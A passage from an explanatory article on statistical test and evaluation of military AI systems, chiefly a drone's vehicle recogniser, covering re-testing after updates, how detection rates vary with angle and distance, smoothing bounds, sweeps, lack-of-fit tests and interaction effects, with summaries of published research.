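All of these claims apply only to the version of the network that the testers examined. Retraining can change weights throughout a network, so an update meant to improve detection at dusk may also change the results at noon. Suppose the contractor delivers new weights after 30 clean random flights, and the next 30 flights are clean too. The upper bound on the new version's failure rate is 9.5%, based on its own 30 flights. Pooling all 60 flights would lower the bound to 4.9%, but that would be right only if both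 versions fail equally often, which the tester doesn't know.

The Department of Defense's developmental-test office wrote on its web page that fixed configurations for testing are "a thing of the past" because developers design these systems to keep evolving, and that testing has to continue after fielding. O'Brien has a more practical rule, which is to hold the system fixed during each test and repeat the test after every update. She therefore recommends designing tests that evaluators can reuse to compare a system with its earlier versions. The Department of Defense's February guidebook calls for testing after a change to address worst cases as well as averages.

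Repeating 60 flights for every update would be very expensive. A new version of a perception network can be tested more cheaply by running it on stored video from earlier flights. This does not work for a control network, because its steering changes what the sensors record next. Stored video also loses its value as a test if the contractor trains on it. O'Brien describes the same problem with published test questions for language models. A model may score well because the questions and answers were in its training data, so she advises evaluators to write their own.

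The problem is harder with AI agents, which are language models that are connected to tools and a memory and pursue a goal by choosing their own steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and promised to test the agents rigorously. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how much confidence such testing could justify. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie established methods, including that it behaves repeatably, that its objectives are stable and that evidence about it stays current. They judged that agents weaken all eight. For example, an agent that keeps notes between sessions may behave differently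 a week after the test even though nobody has updated it.

Richard and colleagues found that the documented practices do not support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. They thought testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature. A tester might show that the system works within a stated set of missions, that its steps were correct as well as its final answer, that software limits on its actions hold while it is running, or how much its results vary between runs. The review leaves out classical machine learning, so it is not direct evidence about a recogniser like the drone's, which keeps the same weights until someone replaces them. For agents, Richard and colleagues propose that evidence should have an expiry condition and that someone should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Commanders would then have to keep reconsidering whether to field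 the system for as long as it is in service.

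## Checking whether performance changes gradually between test points

If the drone's recogniser detects 90% of vehicles at 1 km and 80% at 3 km, a tester who assumes that detection changes smoothly with distance will estimate 85% at 2 km. Testers make the same kind of estimate for aircraft and artillery, and it usually works. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense explained why. Engineers can describe the performance envelope of a physical system with a few limits, such as altitude, cruising speed and weather for an aircraft, or minimum and maximum range for a howitzer. Inside the envelope, performance mostly changes slowly, and engineers know the exceptions. They know from physics that an aircraft or a shell will behave very differently as it nears Mach 1, the speed of sound, and from human factors research that a two-way voice link becomes much harder to use as the delay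 approaches 200 milliseconds. Testers can add runs near these points or avoid them.

Testers of networks have no such list of exceptions. According to the guidebook, in most cases no theory, physical or empirical, can predict where a network's equivalent of Mach 1 will be. Poor performance may also occur in pockets throughout the range of conditions instead of at its edges. Testers who find these pockets still have to describe them briefly enough for operators to use, because a crew can remember a maximum range but not forty combinations of distance, angle and background.

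The warning is about a network's outputs, but the drone test measures a detection rate. That rate is an average over many outputs, so it can change gradually even when the individual outputs do not.

### Score, label and detection rate

For each possible vehicle in a video frame, the recogniser calculates a score between 0 and 1. Common networks do this by chaining weighted sums and simple functions such as max(0, x). Each of these steps is continuous, so the score is too, meaning that a small enough change in the image produces only a small change in the score. But in a network with millions of weights, the score may go from 0.9 to 0.1 over a change too small for a person to see.

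Engineers would like to calculate a limit on how steeply a network's output can change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that limits calculated for a whole network tend to be very loose when the network is powerful. Calculating the exact steepness around a particular image is intractable for networks in general.

A recogniser's label can change abruptly even where its score changes gradually. If the recogniser marks a vehicle whenever the score is above 0.5, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 turns a detection into a miss.

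The detection rate averages the labels over many frames and passes, no two exactly alike, so it can fall over a range of angles even if the label switches at a single angle. Suppose the recogniser always finds the vehicle at aspect angles below 20° and never finds it beyond that. If the tester plans passes at 20°, wind and navigation errors will put about half of them on each side, and the detection rate will be about 50%. The rate will be higher for passes planned at 15° and lower for passes planned at 25°.

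### Why averaging makes the response smoother

The amount of smoothing is easiest to calculate when a drone's true angle is equally likely to be anywhere within 10° of the planned one. Passes planned at 0° cover the angles from −10° to 10°, and passes planned at 5° cover those from −5° to 15°. Three-quarters of the two ranges overlap. Only the remaining quarter can make the average recognition rates differ, so they differ by at most 25 percentage points, however sharply the recogniser's performance changes with angle.

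Navigation errors more often follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with small errors more common than large ones. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved the corresponding limit, which generalises a result that Cohen and colleagues had published earlier that year. It uses the inverse-normal transform, written Φ⁻¹. This converts a rate into the number of standard deviations from the centre of the bell curve below which that share of the curve lies. A rate of 0.50 becomes 0, and a rate of 0.90 becomes 1.28. If r₁ and r₂ are the mean rates at two planned angles that are d degrees apart, and the true angle varies around the plan with a standard deviation of s, then

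|Φ⁻¹(r₁) − Φ⁻¹(r₂)| ≤ d/s

Suppose that s is 5° and the mean detection rate is 0.90 at the first planned angle. For a second angle 5° away, d/s is 1, so the transformed rate can fall by at most 1, from 1.28 to 0.28. A transformed rate of 0.28 corresponds to a detection rate of about 0.61, so the mean detection rate can't drop below that over a 5° step.

The worst case is a recogniser that detects every vehicle up to some cutoff angle and none beyond it. If its mean detection rate at the first planned angle is 0.90, the cutoff must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 6.4°, past that angle. If the tester moves the planned angle 5° towards the cutoff, the margin shrinks to 1.4°, or 0.28 standard deviations. Only 61% of passes then fall within the cutoff, so the mean detection rate drops to 0.61. Salman and colleagues showed that no other pattern of detections and misses with the same initial rate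 can produce a larger drop.

The protection weakens quickly as the step grows or the variation shrinks.

| Distance between planned angles | Lowest possible mean rate if s = 5° | Lowest possible mean rate if s = 1° |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 2.5° | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 5° | 0.61 | Almost 0 |
| 10° | 0.24 | Almost 0 |
| 15° | 0.04 | Almost 0 |

*(The rate at the first angle is 0.90 throughout.)*

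These figures do not justify the drone's original design, which has only two aspect angles, front and side, 90° apart. A mean rate of 0.90 at both angles puts almost no limit on the rate at 45°. If s were 5°, the tester would have to space the angles 5° apart to guarantee that the rate never falls below 0.78 between two tested angles that both score 0.90, which means 19 levels for a single factor.

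The guarantee weakens faster when several factors change at once. To find the size of a step, the tester divides the change in each factor by that factor's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. A change of one standard deviation in each of four factors is therefore a step of 2, which could reduce a rate of 0.90 to 0.24.

The tester also has to know the starting rate, and a few dozen flights give only an estimate of it. If the recogniser finds the vehicle on 18 passes out of 20, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above about 0.72. If the true rate is 0.72, the rate 5° away could be as low as about 0.34.

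Cohen and colleagues originally designed this method to make image labels resistant to small changes in the image. They add random noise to an image many times, run the network on each noisy copy and take the most common label. They stressed that their theorem assumes nothing about the network, since it is unclear which regularities modern networks satisfy. The theorem therefore also applies to a flight test, where the drone needs no artificial noise because its flying errors already vary the angle.

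The limit holds only if the errors have about the same spread at both planned angles and the other nuisance conditions are alike. Otherwise the angle is aliased with whatever else changed, such as the light. A tester can use the limit as a check. Suppose s is 5°, and the rate is 0.90 at one angle and 0.40 at another 5° away, with many passes at each. The transformed rates differ by about 1.5, but the limit is 1, so either something other than the aspect angle changed or s is smaller than the tester thought.

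The limit also applies only to conditions measured on a numerical scale. There is no halfway point between a tank and a personnel carrier, or between scrub and bare ground, so averaging over flying errors gives no guarantee about a change of vehicle type or background. The argument is also weaker for a control network, because each action affects what the sensors record next, and errors can build up instead of averaging out.

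### What the average hides

Suppose a recogniser detects every vehicle except those at aspect angles between 44° and 46°, which it always misses. If the actual angles on passes planned at 45° are normally distributed around 45° with a standard deviation of 5°, about 16% of those passes will fall inside this band, and the mean detection rate will be about 84%.

| Planned aspect angle | 35° | 40° | 45° | 50° | 55° |
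|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean detection rate | 98% | 90% | 84% | 90% | 98% |

A tester would see a gentle dip and could easily fit a curve to it that gives accurate averages over many passes. But those averages don't apply to a drone that hovers while it watches a parked vehicle. If the drone hovers at 45° and drifts by only half a degree, it will miss the vehicle almost the whole time, and the crew may conclude that the road is empty. An opponent who discovers the weakness can exploit it, for example by parking vehicles at 45° to a road that drones usually follow.

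In the method of Cohen and colleagues, the classifier itself does the averaging by taking a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. In the drone test, the averaging happens only in the tester's calculations, so the recogniser in the field is as brittle as before. A smooth average is enough reason to use a designed experiment to measure average performance, but it provides little information about worst-case performance.

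Very precise flying can also mislead testers. If a skilled test crew holds every pass within 1° of the plan, the results will vary more sharply with angle than those of ordinary crews, and the result at one exact angle may be unusually good or bad. Testers can avoid this by drawing the actual angle of each pass at random from the spread they expect in the field, so that they measure the smoothed response they intend to report. They should also record the angle achieved on each pass so they can look for a pattern in the misses.

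### Experiments on small changes to an image or a pose

The argument so far shows that a steep or jagged response is possible. In the late 2010s, researchers began to measure how common such responses are.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six image classifiers on pairs of images made from 1,000 photographs. The images in each pair differed by one pixel of position or size, which people could not notice. One procedure cut a random square out of the photograph and then shifted the square by one pixel. The others shrank the photograph, placed it on a larger background, and moved or enlarged it by one pixel. A network's top label changed in up to 30% of pairs. With the cropping procedure, which is closest to how developers train such networks, the label changed in 5% to 14% of pairs for the five networks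 whose results the paper tabulates.

The scores were much steadier than the labels. When the photograph sat on a black background, one network changed its label in 20% of pairs, but the score of the original label moved by less than 9 percentage points on average.

A one-pixel shift could correct as many labels as it spoils, leaving accuracy over 1,000 photographs the same, so these figures don't show that average accuracy changed. For the drone, shifts of this size happen between almost any two frames, so they mostly act as nuisance variation within a pass. They matter more for a decision based on a single frame.

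Azulay and Weiss traced the problem to two causes. First, these networks skip positions as they pass information from layer to layer. In one network the combined skipping factor was 60, so the network could be expected to treat a shifted image identically for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. Second, developers train networks on shifted copies of their images, but this teaches the networks to ignore shifts only in images that closely resemble the training set. Modern networks "still struggle with small realistic image transformations", according to the subtitle of *Lost in Translation* (2024).

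Larger changes of angle are closer to what the drone's tester varies. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 detailed digital objects, 20 of them vehicles, against a plain background. A standard image classifier labelled 83% of the pictures correctly when the objects were in ordinary poses, slightly better than it did on real photographs. When they placed each object at random positions and rotations, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of cases for the median object.

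That figure alone should not worry a tester much, because a drone will never see most of the random poses, such as a fire engine upside down or partly out of view. In a more relevant experiment, Alcorn and colleagues chose 100 poses of each object that the network had labelled correctly. They changed one measurement at a time, such as pitch, to 100 random values and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. The medians were about 10° for yaw (turning left or right), 8° for pitch and 9° for roll. A 5.4% change in the object's apparent size was also enough to cause an error.

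A network that is right at one angle can therefore be wrong 10° away, which is much less than the 30° between the drone's two depression angles. There may be errors even closer to the correct pose than the experiment found, because 100 random values over a full circle are 3.6° apart on average. However, the starting poses came from the random search, and many were probably unusual poses that the network only just recognised.

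YOLOv3, a different kind of network that detects objects, also got 75.5% of the failing poses wrong for the 13 objects that both networks had categories for. Training on the failing poses cut another classifier's median error on the same 30 objects from 99.67% to 6.7%, but the classifier still mislabelled 89.2% of random poses of other objects from the same categories. Extra training on one model of tank may therefore do little to help a network recognize another model.

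### Recent measurements across viewing angles

Radar gives the clearest recent evidence for a military tester. Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image of the ground from a moving aircraft, day or night and in any weather. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a large set of these images, showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. It reports that methods that did well on older, simpler data performed poorly when the angle and scene changed.

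Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used these images to measure how accuracy depends on the gap between the test angle and the training angles. He trained networks on all 14 possible selections of one, two or three angles and tested them at the angles he had left out. Every network trained on 230 images of each vehicle type, regardless of the number of angles. He repeated each training three times. The table gives the results for networks trained on a single angle. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

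| Training angle | Accuracy at 15° | At 30° | At 45° | At 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 82.8% |

Accuracy falls steadily on either side of the training angle. Measured accuracy at the training angle is slightly inflated because Shaya used the same images to choose which version of the network to keep.

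A classical two-level test could be badly wrong even if performance changes smoothly with angle. Suppose the contractor trained the network at 30° and the tester, who doesn't know this, tests at 15° and 60°. The results are 58.5% and 30.0%, and a straight line between them gives 49% at 30° and about 40% at 45°. The real figures are 87.8% and 71.0%. The tester would report a poor recogniser and miss the angles at which it works well.

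Shaya's results also qualify the guidebook's statement that no theory predicts where performance will change. Averaged over all the combinations he tried, accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. The number of training angles made almost no difference, and adding a distant angle sometimes lowered accuracy because it left fewer images at the nearer one. Testers who know which angles are in the training data can therefore roughly predict where performance will drop, and can set test levels both at those angles and in the gaps between them. Accuracy still varied at a given distance, ranging from 37% to 73% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, depending on the angles involved.

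An average over vehicle types can hide poor performance on a few of them. When most types had training images at the test angle and a few did not, the network was less accurate on those few than if no type had such images, at 9.0% instead of 22.4% for a gap of 45°. It mostly mistook them for vehicles it had seen at that angle. Armies are likely to have many images of their own vehicles and few of an enemy's newest ones, so a tester should check the response to angle separately for each vehicle type.

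Shaya also found that networks trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes scored 96.8% on other images from those scenes but 22.8% on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. When he blanked out the background and left only the vehicle, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar background had caused some of the errors. Averaging over flying errors would not smooth out such a change. A tester has to include the backgrounds that matter as separate levels.

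This is a single-author preprint, and each image contained one vehicle, so the networks only had to name the vehicle, not find it. The four angles are also 15° apart. The steady decline in the table shows that average performance changes gradually on that scale, but the table would not show a narrow dip at 37°.

Recent networks for ordinary camera images are also sensitive to viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared several large vision networks on views increasingly far from the reference views. Accuracy generally declined as the views became more different, but the size of the decline varied widely between networks and objects. Some networks got much worse at extreme views, while the results for a stove hardly changed. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well networks that combine images and text could judge how far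 a task had progressed. Most did substantially worse when the camera position changed, especially small and medium-sized networks. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests of networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Their success rates fell from over 90% to below 30% when the testers disturbed the camera's position.

These results are averages, and they mostly fit a response that is steep but gradual. The drone's recogniser has its own training data, so they are not direct evidence about it. The tester has to check it, and can do so in four ways.

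### Sweeping along one factor

In a sweep, the tester changes one factor in small steps and keeps the others fixed. The drone can sweep distance in a single pass. It has to fly straight down the line of sight towards the vehicle, because at constant height the depression angle would change as the distance shrinks. At a depression angle of 15°, it descends from about 780 m to 260 m as the distance falls from 3 km to 1 km. At 30 metres per second and 30 frames per second, the pass yields about 2,000 frames, or one per metre.

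The tester should plot the score as well as the label. If the response is smooth, the scores will rise or fall gradually, with some scatter. A cliff appears as a sudden, lasting drop, and a pocket of failure as a dip that recovers. When the score stays near the threshold, small changes can flip the label back and forth even if the response is smooth.

A single sweep can't show whether distance or something accidental, such as a gust or a patch of glare, caused a dip in performance. The tester should repeat the sweep, preferably with the vehicle parked somewhere else. A dip that reappears at 2.4 km is probably an effect of distance, whereas one that moves is nuisance variation.

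Sweeps flown as separate passes at fixed distances are much coarser. Steps of 100 m would always hit a failure that covers 200 m, but would hit one that covers 20 m only about one time in five.

The main weakness of a sweep is that it tests only one combination of the other factors. In the drone test, the other six factors have 64 combinations of levels. If the dip at 2.4 km occurs only at dusk in scrub, one randomly chosen sweep would have a 25% chance of finding it, and eight would have about a 90% chance. The tester could do better by setting the other six factors according to the eight-run plan. That plan includes every combination of levels of any two factors, so its eight sweeps would be certain to include dusk with scrub.

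### Closely spaced pairs of runs

Testers can also copy Azulay and Weiss's experiment by choosing many different conditions and making two runs at each, with a small difference between the runs. This covers more of the range of conditions than a sweep does, but each pair shows only how performance changes near one condition. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a research centre funded by the US government, advised defence evaluators to assess a network's smoothness by applying small changes and corruptions to its input data. It wanted performance to degrade gracefully as the data become less like the training data.

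For a perception network, the cheapest pairs of nearby test points come from stored video. The tester shifts or slightly enlarges each frame, runs the recogniser again and counts how often the label changes. This requires no new flights, but shifting a frame does not show a new side of the vehicle or change its shadow. To test those changes, the tester needs two passes whose planned angles differ by, say, 2°.

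Even two identical passes would give different rates, so the tester has to compare the close pairs with exact repeats. A useful measure is half the average squared difference within pairs:

V = average of (y₁ − y₂)² / 2

For exact repeats, V estimates the nuisance variance. If the response is smooth, V will be about the same for very close pairs. If V is clearly larger for those pairs, the response changes noticeably over that small distance. Suppose repeats have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so V is 100, and V is 250 for passes planned 2° apart. A real change of Δ points between two passes adds Δ²/2 to V, so the extra 150 corresponds to a typical change of about 17 points over 2°.

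With 15 repeat pairs and 15 close pairs, V for the close pairs must be about 2.4 times V for the repeats for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. That takes 60 passes for one small gap in one factor, so testers should do as much of this testing as possible with stored video or in simulation.

Pairs of closely spaced runs are poor at finding isolated, abrupt changes in performance. If detection collapses at 2.2 km, two runs 50 m apart will reveal it only if they fall on either side of that distance. For a pair placed at random between 1 km and 3 km, the chance of this is about 2.5%. Pairs also reveal little about slow curvature, because a response that bends gradually over 2 km barely changes over 50 m.

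### Centre points

Testers can test for curvature by making several runs, called centre points, with every numerical factor at its midpoint. If the model with main effects and interactions is right, the average result at the centre should equal the average of all the runs at the high and low levels.

With 16 factorial runs, four centre runs and a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

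10 × √(1/16 + 1/4) ≈ 5.6 points

A difference of about 11 points is significant if the tester knows the standard deviation from long experience. If the tester must estimate it from the four centre runs alone, the difference has to be about 18 points.

A large difference between the measured and expected averages at the centre does not show which factor has a curved effect, and the curved effects of two factors can cancel out. If detection is 15 points better than expected at middle distances and 15 points worse at middle aspect angles, the average at the centre will match the expected value. Centre points, like a single midpoint run, also miss failures elsewhere.

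Another difficulty is that factors such as vehicle type and background have no midpoint. To make a fair comparison, the tester has to spread the centre runs over both vehicle types and both backgrounds. The scatter among those runs then includes the effects of vehicle type and background as well as nuisance variation.

### The lack-of-fit test

The lack-of-fit test works on any set of runs in which some conditions are repeated and there are more distinct conditions than coefficients in the equation. It compares the scatter among repeats at the same condition, which comes only from nuisance variation, with the distances between the average at each condition and the fitted equation. If the averages are further from the equation than nuisance variation can explain, the equation has the wrong shape.

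A hypothetical recogniser performs poorly around 2.5 km. The tester flies three passes at each of five distances and fits a straight line to the results.

| Distance | Average detection rate (three passes) | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 km | 92% | 92.0% |
| 1.5 km | 88% | 85.6% |
| 2.0 km | 84% | 79.2% |
| 2.5 km | 56% | 72.8% |
| 3.0 km | 76% | 66.4% |

The squared gaps between the averages and the line add up to about 403. The tester multiplies this by 3, for the three passes behind each average, and divides by 3, for the five distances minus the line's two coefficients, which gives 403 again. If repeat passes have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100, and dividing 403 by 100 gives an F ratio of 4.0. This is just above the 5% threshold of 3.7 for a test of this size, so the tester can reject the straight line. If the standard deviation were 15 points,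 F would be 1.8, and the test would not distinguish a 24-point dip from noise.

In that case, the tester should not accept the straight line's estimates, which are too low at 3 km and too high at 2.5 km. Adding a curved term to the equation would not help much, since a smooth curve can't follow a narrow dip. Plotting the five averages is more informative than the test.

If the tester had skipped 2.5 km and flown only at 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 km, the four averages would lie exactly on a straight line that falls by 8 points per kilometre. F would be zero, and the equation would predict 80% at 2.5 km, where the true figure is 56%. A lack-of-fit test can detect errors in the equation only at the conditions the tester has flown.

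Some designs leave no data for testing how well the equation fits. The eight-run design for seven factors, for example, uses all eight results to estimate eight coefficients, so the equation fits perfectly whatever the recogniser does. Treating video frames from one pass as repeats makes the nuisance variation look much smaller than it is, so almost any equation will appear to fit badly. Even a real lack of fit does not prove that performance changes abruptly, because leaving an interaction out of the equation can produce the same result.

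### What to do with the results

A tester with a few dozen flights can't run all these checks in the air. It makes sense to start with stored video and simulation, and to ask the contractor which distances, angles and backgrounds the training data cover. The tester can then use the flights to check the gaps in that coverage and any suspicious drops in performance.

If the sweeps show a single sharp drop in performance at a known point, the tester can run a separate designed experiment on each side of it, as NIST recommends for a response that is smooth only in pieces. If the labels switch back and forth but the detection rate changes gradually, a designed experiment on the rate is still reasonable, as long as the tester varies the angles in the test as much as they will vary in the field. In the report, the tester should tell commanders that the predicted rates are averages over that variation,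 and that a drone holding one fixed position may do much better or worse.

If dips keep turning up in different places, the tester should stop trusting the equation and its margins of error between the tested points. Random runs can still measure average performance, and the remaining effort should go into searching for the failures, perhaps with a surrogate model (a fast-running statistical model that predicts results in untested conditions).

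## Checking whether a few factors and simple interactions explain the results

Even if the drone's detection rate changes gradually with distance and angle, a 16-run test can still mislead the tester, because it also assumes that only a few effects are large (effect sparsity) and that main effects tend to outweigh interactions (effect hierarchy). A recogniser that fails under just one combination of conditions violates both assumptions.

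### One bad combination

Suppose the army will use the drone in winter, and the tester studies three factors with two levels each: high or low sun, bare or snowy ground, and vehicles uncovered or under camouflage netting. The recogniser finds 90% of vehicles in seven of the eight combinations, but 10% when low sun, snow and netting occur together.

| Run | Low sun | Snow | Netting | Hard conditions | Detection rate |
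|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | + | − | − | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | − | + | − | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | + | + | − | 2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | − | − | + | 1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | + | − | + | 2 | 0.9 |
| 7 | − | + | + | 2 | 0.9 |
| 8 | + | + | + | 3 | 0.1 |

The four low-sun runs average 0.7 and the four high-sun runs average 0.9, so the main effect of low sun is −0.2. The main effects of snow and netting, the three two-factor interactions and the three-factor interaction are also −0.2, because each of the seven effects compares four runs that include run 8 with four runs that don't. The three-factor interaction is as large as any main effect, and the tester has no small effects to treat as noise.

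Analysts can sometimes remove an interaction by transforming the response. Suppose the detection rate is 1 without snow or netting, and each of them halves it. The rate is then 0.5 with either one and 0.25 with both, so the two factors interact in percentage points but not on a log scale. No transformation removes the interactions in the winter test, because its response has only two values. A transformed response also has only two, and each of the seven effects is still a quarter of the difference between them.

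A tester who can make only four flights gets a different answer depending on which four they fly. The usual choice is either the runs with an odd number of hard conditions (2, 3, 5 and 8) or the runs with an even number (1, 4, 6 and 7).

The odd half gives three main effects of −0.4, twice their true size. In a four-run half, each main effect is aliased with the interaction of the other two factors, and here the two have the same sign, so they add. The fitted equation gives the correct rate for run 8, but it predicts 0.5 for any two hard conditions, where the true rate is 0.9. For a vehicle in the easiest conditions it predicts 1.3, an impossible rate.

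In the even half, the same aliased effects cancel out. All four flights score 0.9, so the tester finds no effects and the equation predicts 0.9 for run 8, but the true score is 0.1. This half includes every combination of levels of any two factors, so testing all pairs of conditions can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined.

If a failure occurs only when k two-level conditions are all present, and it lowers the detection rate by d, a full factorial in those factors splits it into 2ᵏ − 1 effects, each of size d/2ᵏ⁻¹. An 80-point drop that needs two conditions appears as three effects of 40 points. The same drop, if it needs four conditions, appears as 15 effects of 10 points. With a standard deviation of 10 points between flights, each effect is only twice its standard error in a 16-run test.

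Recording the recogniser's scores as well as its labels can help where a transformation cannot. Suppose its average score is 0.90 in the easiest conditions, and each hard condition lowers it by 0.15 whatever the others are. The score is then 0.60 with two hard conditions and 0.45 with all three. If the recogniser marks a vehicle whenever the score is above 0.5, it misses only in run 8, so the labels show a three-factor interaction even though the scores have only main effects. The even half gives scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60, and an equation fitted to them predicts 0.45 for run 8, so four flights without a miss would have predicted the failure. This is a good reason for testers to ask the contractor for scores as well as labels, although scores won't help if they are also high in seven combinations and collapse in the eighth.

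### Tests of every combination of several image changes

The most direct way to find out how often networks behave like the winter recogniser is to test a network on every combination of several conditions and see whether its results on the simple combinations predict its results on the complicated ones.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, did this with five civilian models. One reads handwritten digits, one classifies small photographs, one recognises German traffic signs, one (a version of the YOLO detector) finds objects in street scenes filmed from a car, and one judges whether two written questions mean the same thing. For each model they chose changes to the inputs that should not alter the correct answer, such as more brightness, less contrast or a few typing errors. Each change had six levels, from none to severe. Three changes give 6³ = 216 combinations and four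 give 6⁴ = 1,296, and they measured accuracy at all of them, on between 1,000 and 12,630 inputs.

In the simplest case, the changes act independently. If one change alone leaves accuracy at 90%, another at 80% and a third at 70%, all three together should leave it at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. On a logarithmic scale, this is an equation with main effects only. Because testers cannot know in advance whether changes are independent, Arif and colleagues trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) as a surrogate model on combinations of at most two changes, then used it to predict accuracy under three.

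Over 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. That figure slightly overstates how well the method predicts new combinations, because it covers all 216 combinations, including the 91 with two changes or fewer that the surrogate model was trained on. If all the larger errors fell among the other 125, as many as one in six of those predictions could have been more than 10 points off. The 27 combinations in which all three changes are at their more severe levels are a harder test. The surrogate model was trained on none of them, and its estimate of their average accuracy was off by at most about 11 points for any of the five models.

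This method would fail on the winter recogniser, which does well only on the seven combinations with two hard conditions or fewer. A surrogate model trained on those seven would predict 90% for the eighth. The results are therefore evidence that such large surprises were uncommon in these five models.

The evidence is weaker for rare failures than for averages. Arif and colleagues also found that starting with combinations that contain few changes gave better predictions than choosing combinations at random, and that testing 20 to 30% of the combinations was enough for most of the models. But they judged the predictions by mean squared error, which one disastrous combination barely affects. Missing an 80-point failure in one of 216 combinations adds only about 0.003 to it.

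Predictions were less accurate for the digit and traffic-sign models than for the others. Arif and colleagues attributed this to the combined effect of several changes, which becomes harder to predict as the changes grow in number and severity. They also suggested that some changes may have little or no effect on the models that were easiest to predict. This offers limited reassurance because a network unaffected by a mild change in contrast may still be strongly affected by snow.

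They made all the changes digitally, to finished images. Lowering the contrast of a photograph doesn't lengthen the shadows or put snow on a tank's hull. None of the five networks is military, either. Full factorial results for a military recogniser would be much better evidence, and a tester should ask the contractor and the programme office whether any exist.

Interactions can arise from gaps in the training data. In the radar networks that Shaya tested, the effect of the angle depended on the type of vehicle because the training data included some types at that angle and not others. A contractor may likewise have plenty of images with snow and plenty with netting but none with both. Testers who ask for a list of the conditions in the training data should also ask which combinations the data contains.

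### Interactions among the parts of one image

Researchers who try to explain a network's individual decisions have studied interactions in much more detail, but their factors are parts of the input. They choose about ten patches of an image, or ten words of a sentence, and blank them out in every possible combination. Each patch or word is a factor with two levels, visible and blank, so ten of them give a full factorial of 1,024 runs, which a computer can finish quickly.

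Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, described the results with "AND" interactions, which contribute to the network's confidence only when all the patches involved are visible. For two patches the interaction is

I(1,2) = u(1,2) − u(1) − u(2)

where u is the gain in confidence over a completely blank input when only the listed patches are visible. Larger sets follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting.

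They proved that only a small share of the possible interactions can be large if (1) no interaction involves more than a certain number of patches, (2) the network's average confidence rises as more of the input is visible, and (3) average confidence does not fall too steeply as parts of the input are removed. The proof doesn't depend on the type of network. For three language models and 1,000 sentences, with ten words chosen from each, the second condition held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences. The models had on average about 30 to 50 sizeable interactions per sentence out of 1,024 possible, while the theoretical maximum was about 180 to 290.

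Ren and colleagues also listed five cases in which interactions are not sparse:

- The network's output contains random noise.
- The output depends only on how many parts are visible, for example on whether the number is odd or even.
- The network responds if any one of many parts is present, an "OR" relationship.
- The output rises and falls periodically.
- The task needs every part of the input, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

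Random noise matters for flight tests, which always contain nuisance variation. An AND interaction of order m is a sum of 2ᵐ results, so its noise variance grows in proportion to 2ᵐ. The tester's factorial effects don't have this problem, because each one uses every run and they all have the same standard error.

The OR case shows that sparsity depends on how the analyst describes the data. If low sun, snow and netting are the three things that can be "present" in the winter test, the failure is a single AND interaction of −0.8 and the other six interactions are zero. If high sun, bare ground and an uncovered vehicle are the things that can be present, the recogniser works when at least one of them is, which is an OR relationship. The same eight results then give seven AND interactions of 0.8 or −0.8. All seven factorial effects are 0.2 in size under both descriptions, though four of them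 change sign. A four-run test can therefore fail even when the network is sparse by the measure that Ren and colleagues used.

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, used both AND and OR interactions, which removes that difficulty. They replaced the earlier conditions with two, that average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible and that it rises smoothly. Both conditions held for most inputs to the image classifiers, language models and three-dimensional point recognition network they examined. The number of sizeable interactions per input averaged between 10 and 79 across models, out of 1,024 or 2,048 possible ones, and the 100 largest were enough to reproduce almost all the variation in the networks' outputs. Part of this sparsity comes from the method, since they chose the set of interactions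 with the smallest total size that fitted the outputs. But a set that small could not have fitted so well if the networks' behaviour had been complicated.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports the finding closest to the tester's own calculations. It uses Fourier coefficients, which are the coefficients of the tester's equation apart from some changes of sign. It reports that interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that when a set of inputs has a large interaction, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. To measure this, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues listed the sets with the largest coefficients and calculated, for each one, the share of its subsets with one input fewer that were also on the list. In 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, the share was always above 80%.

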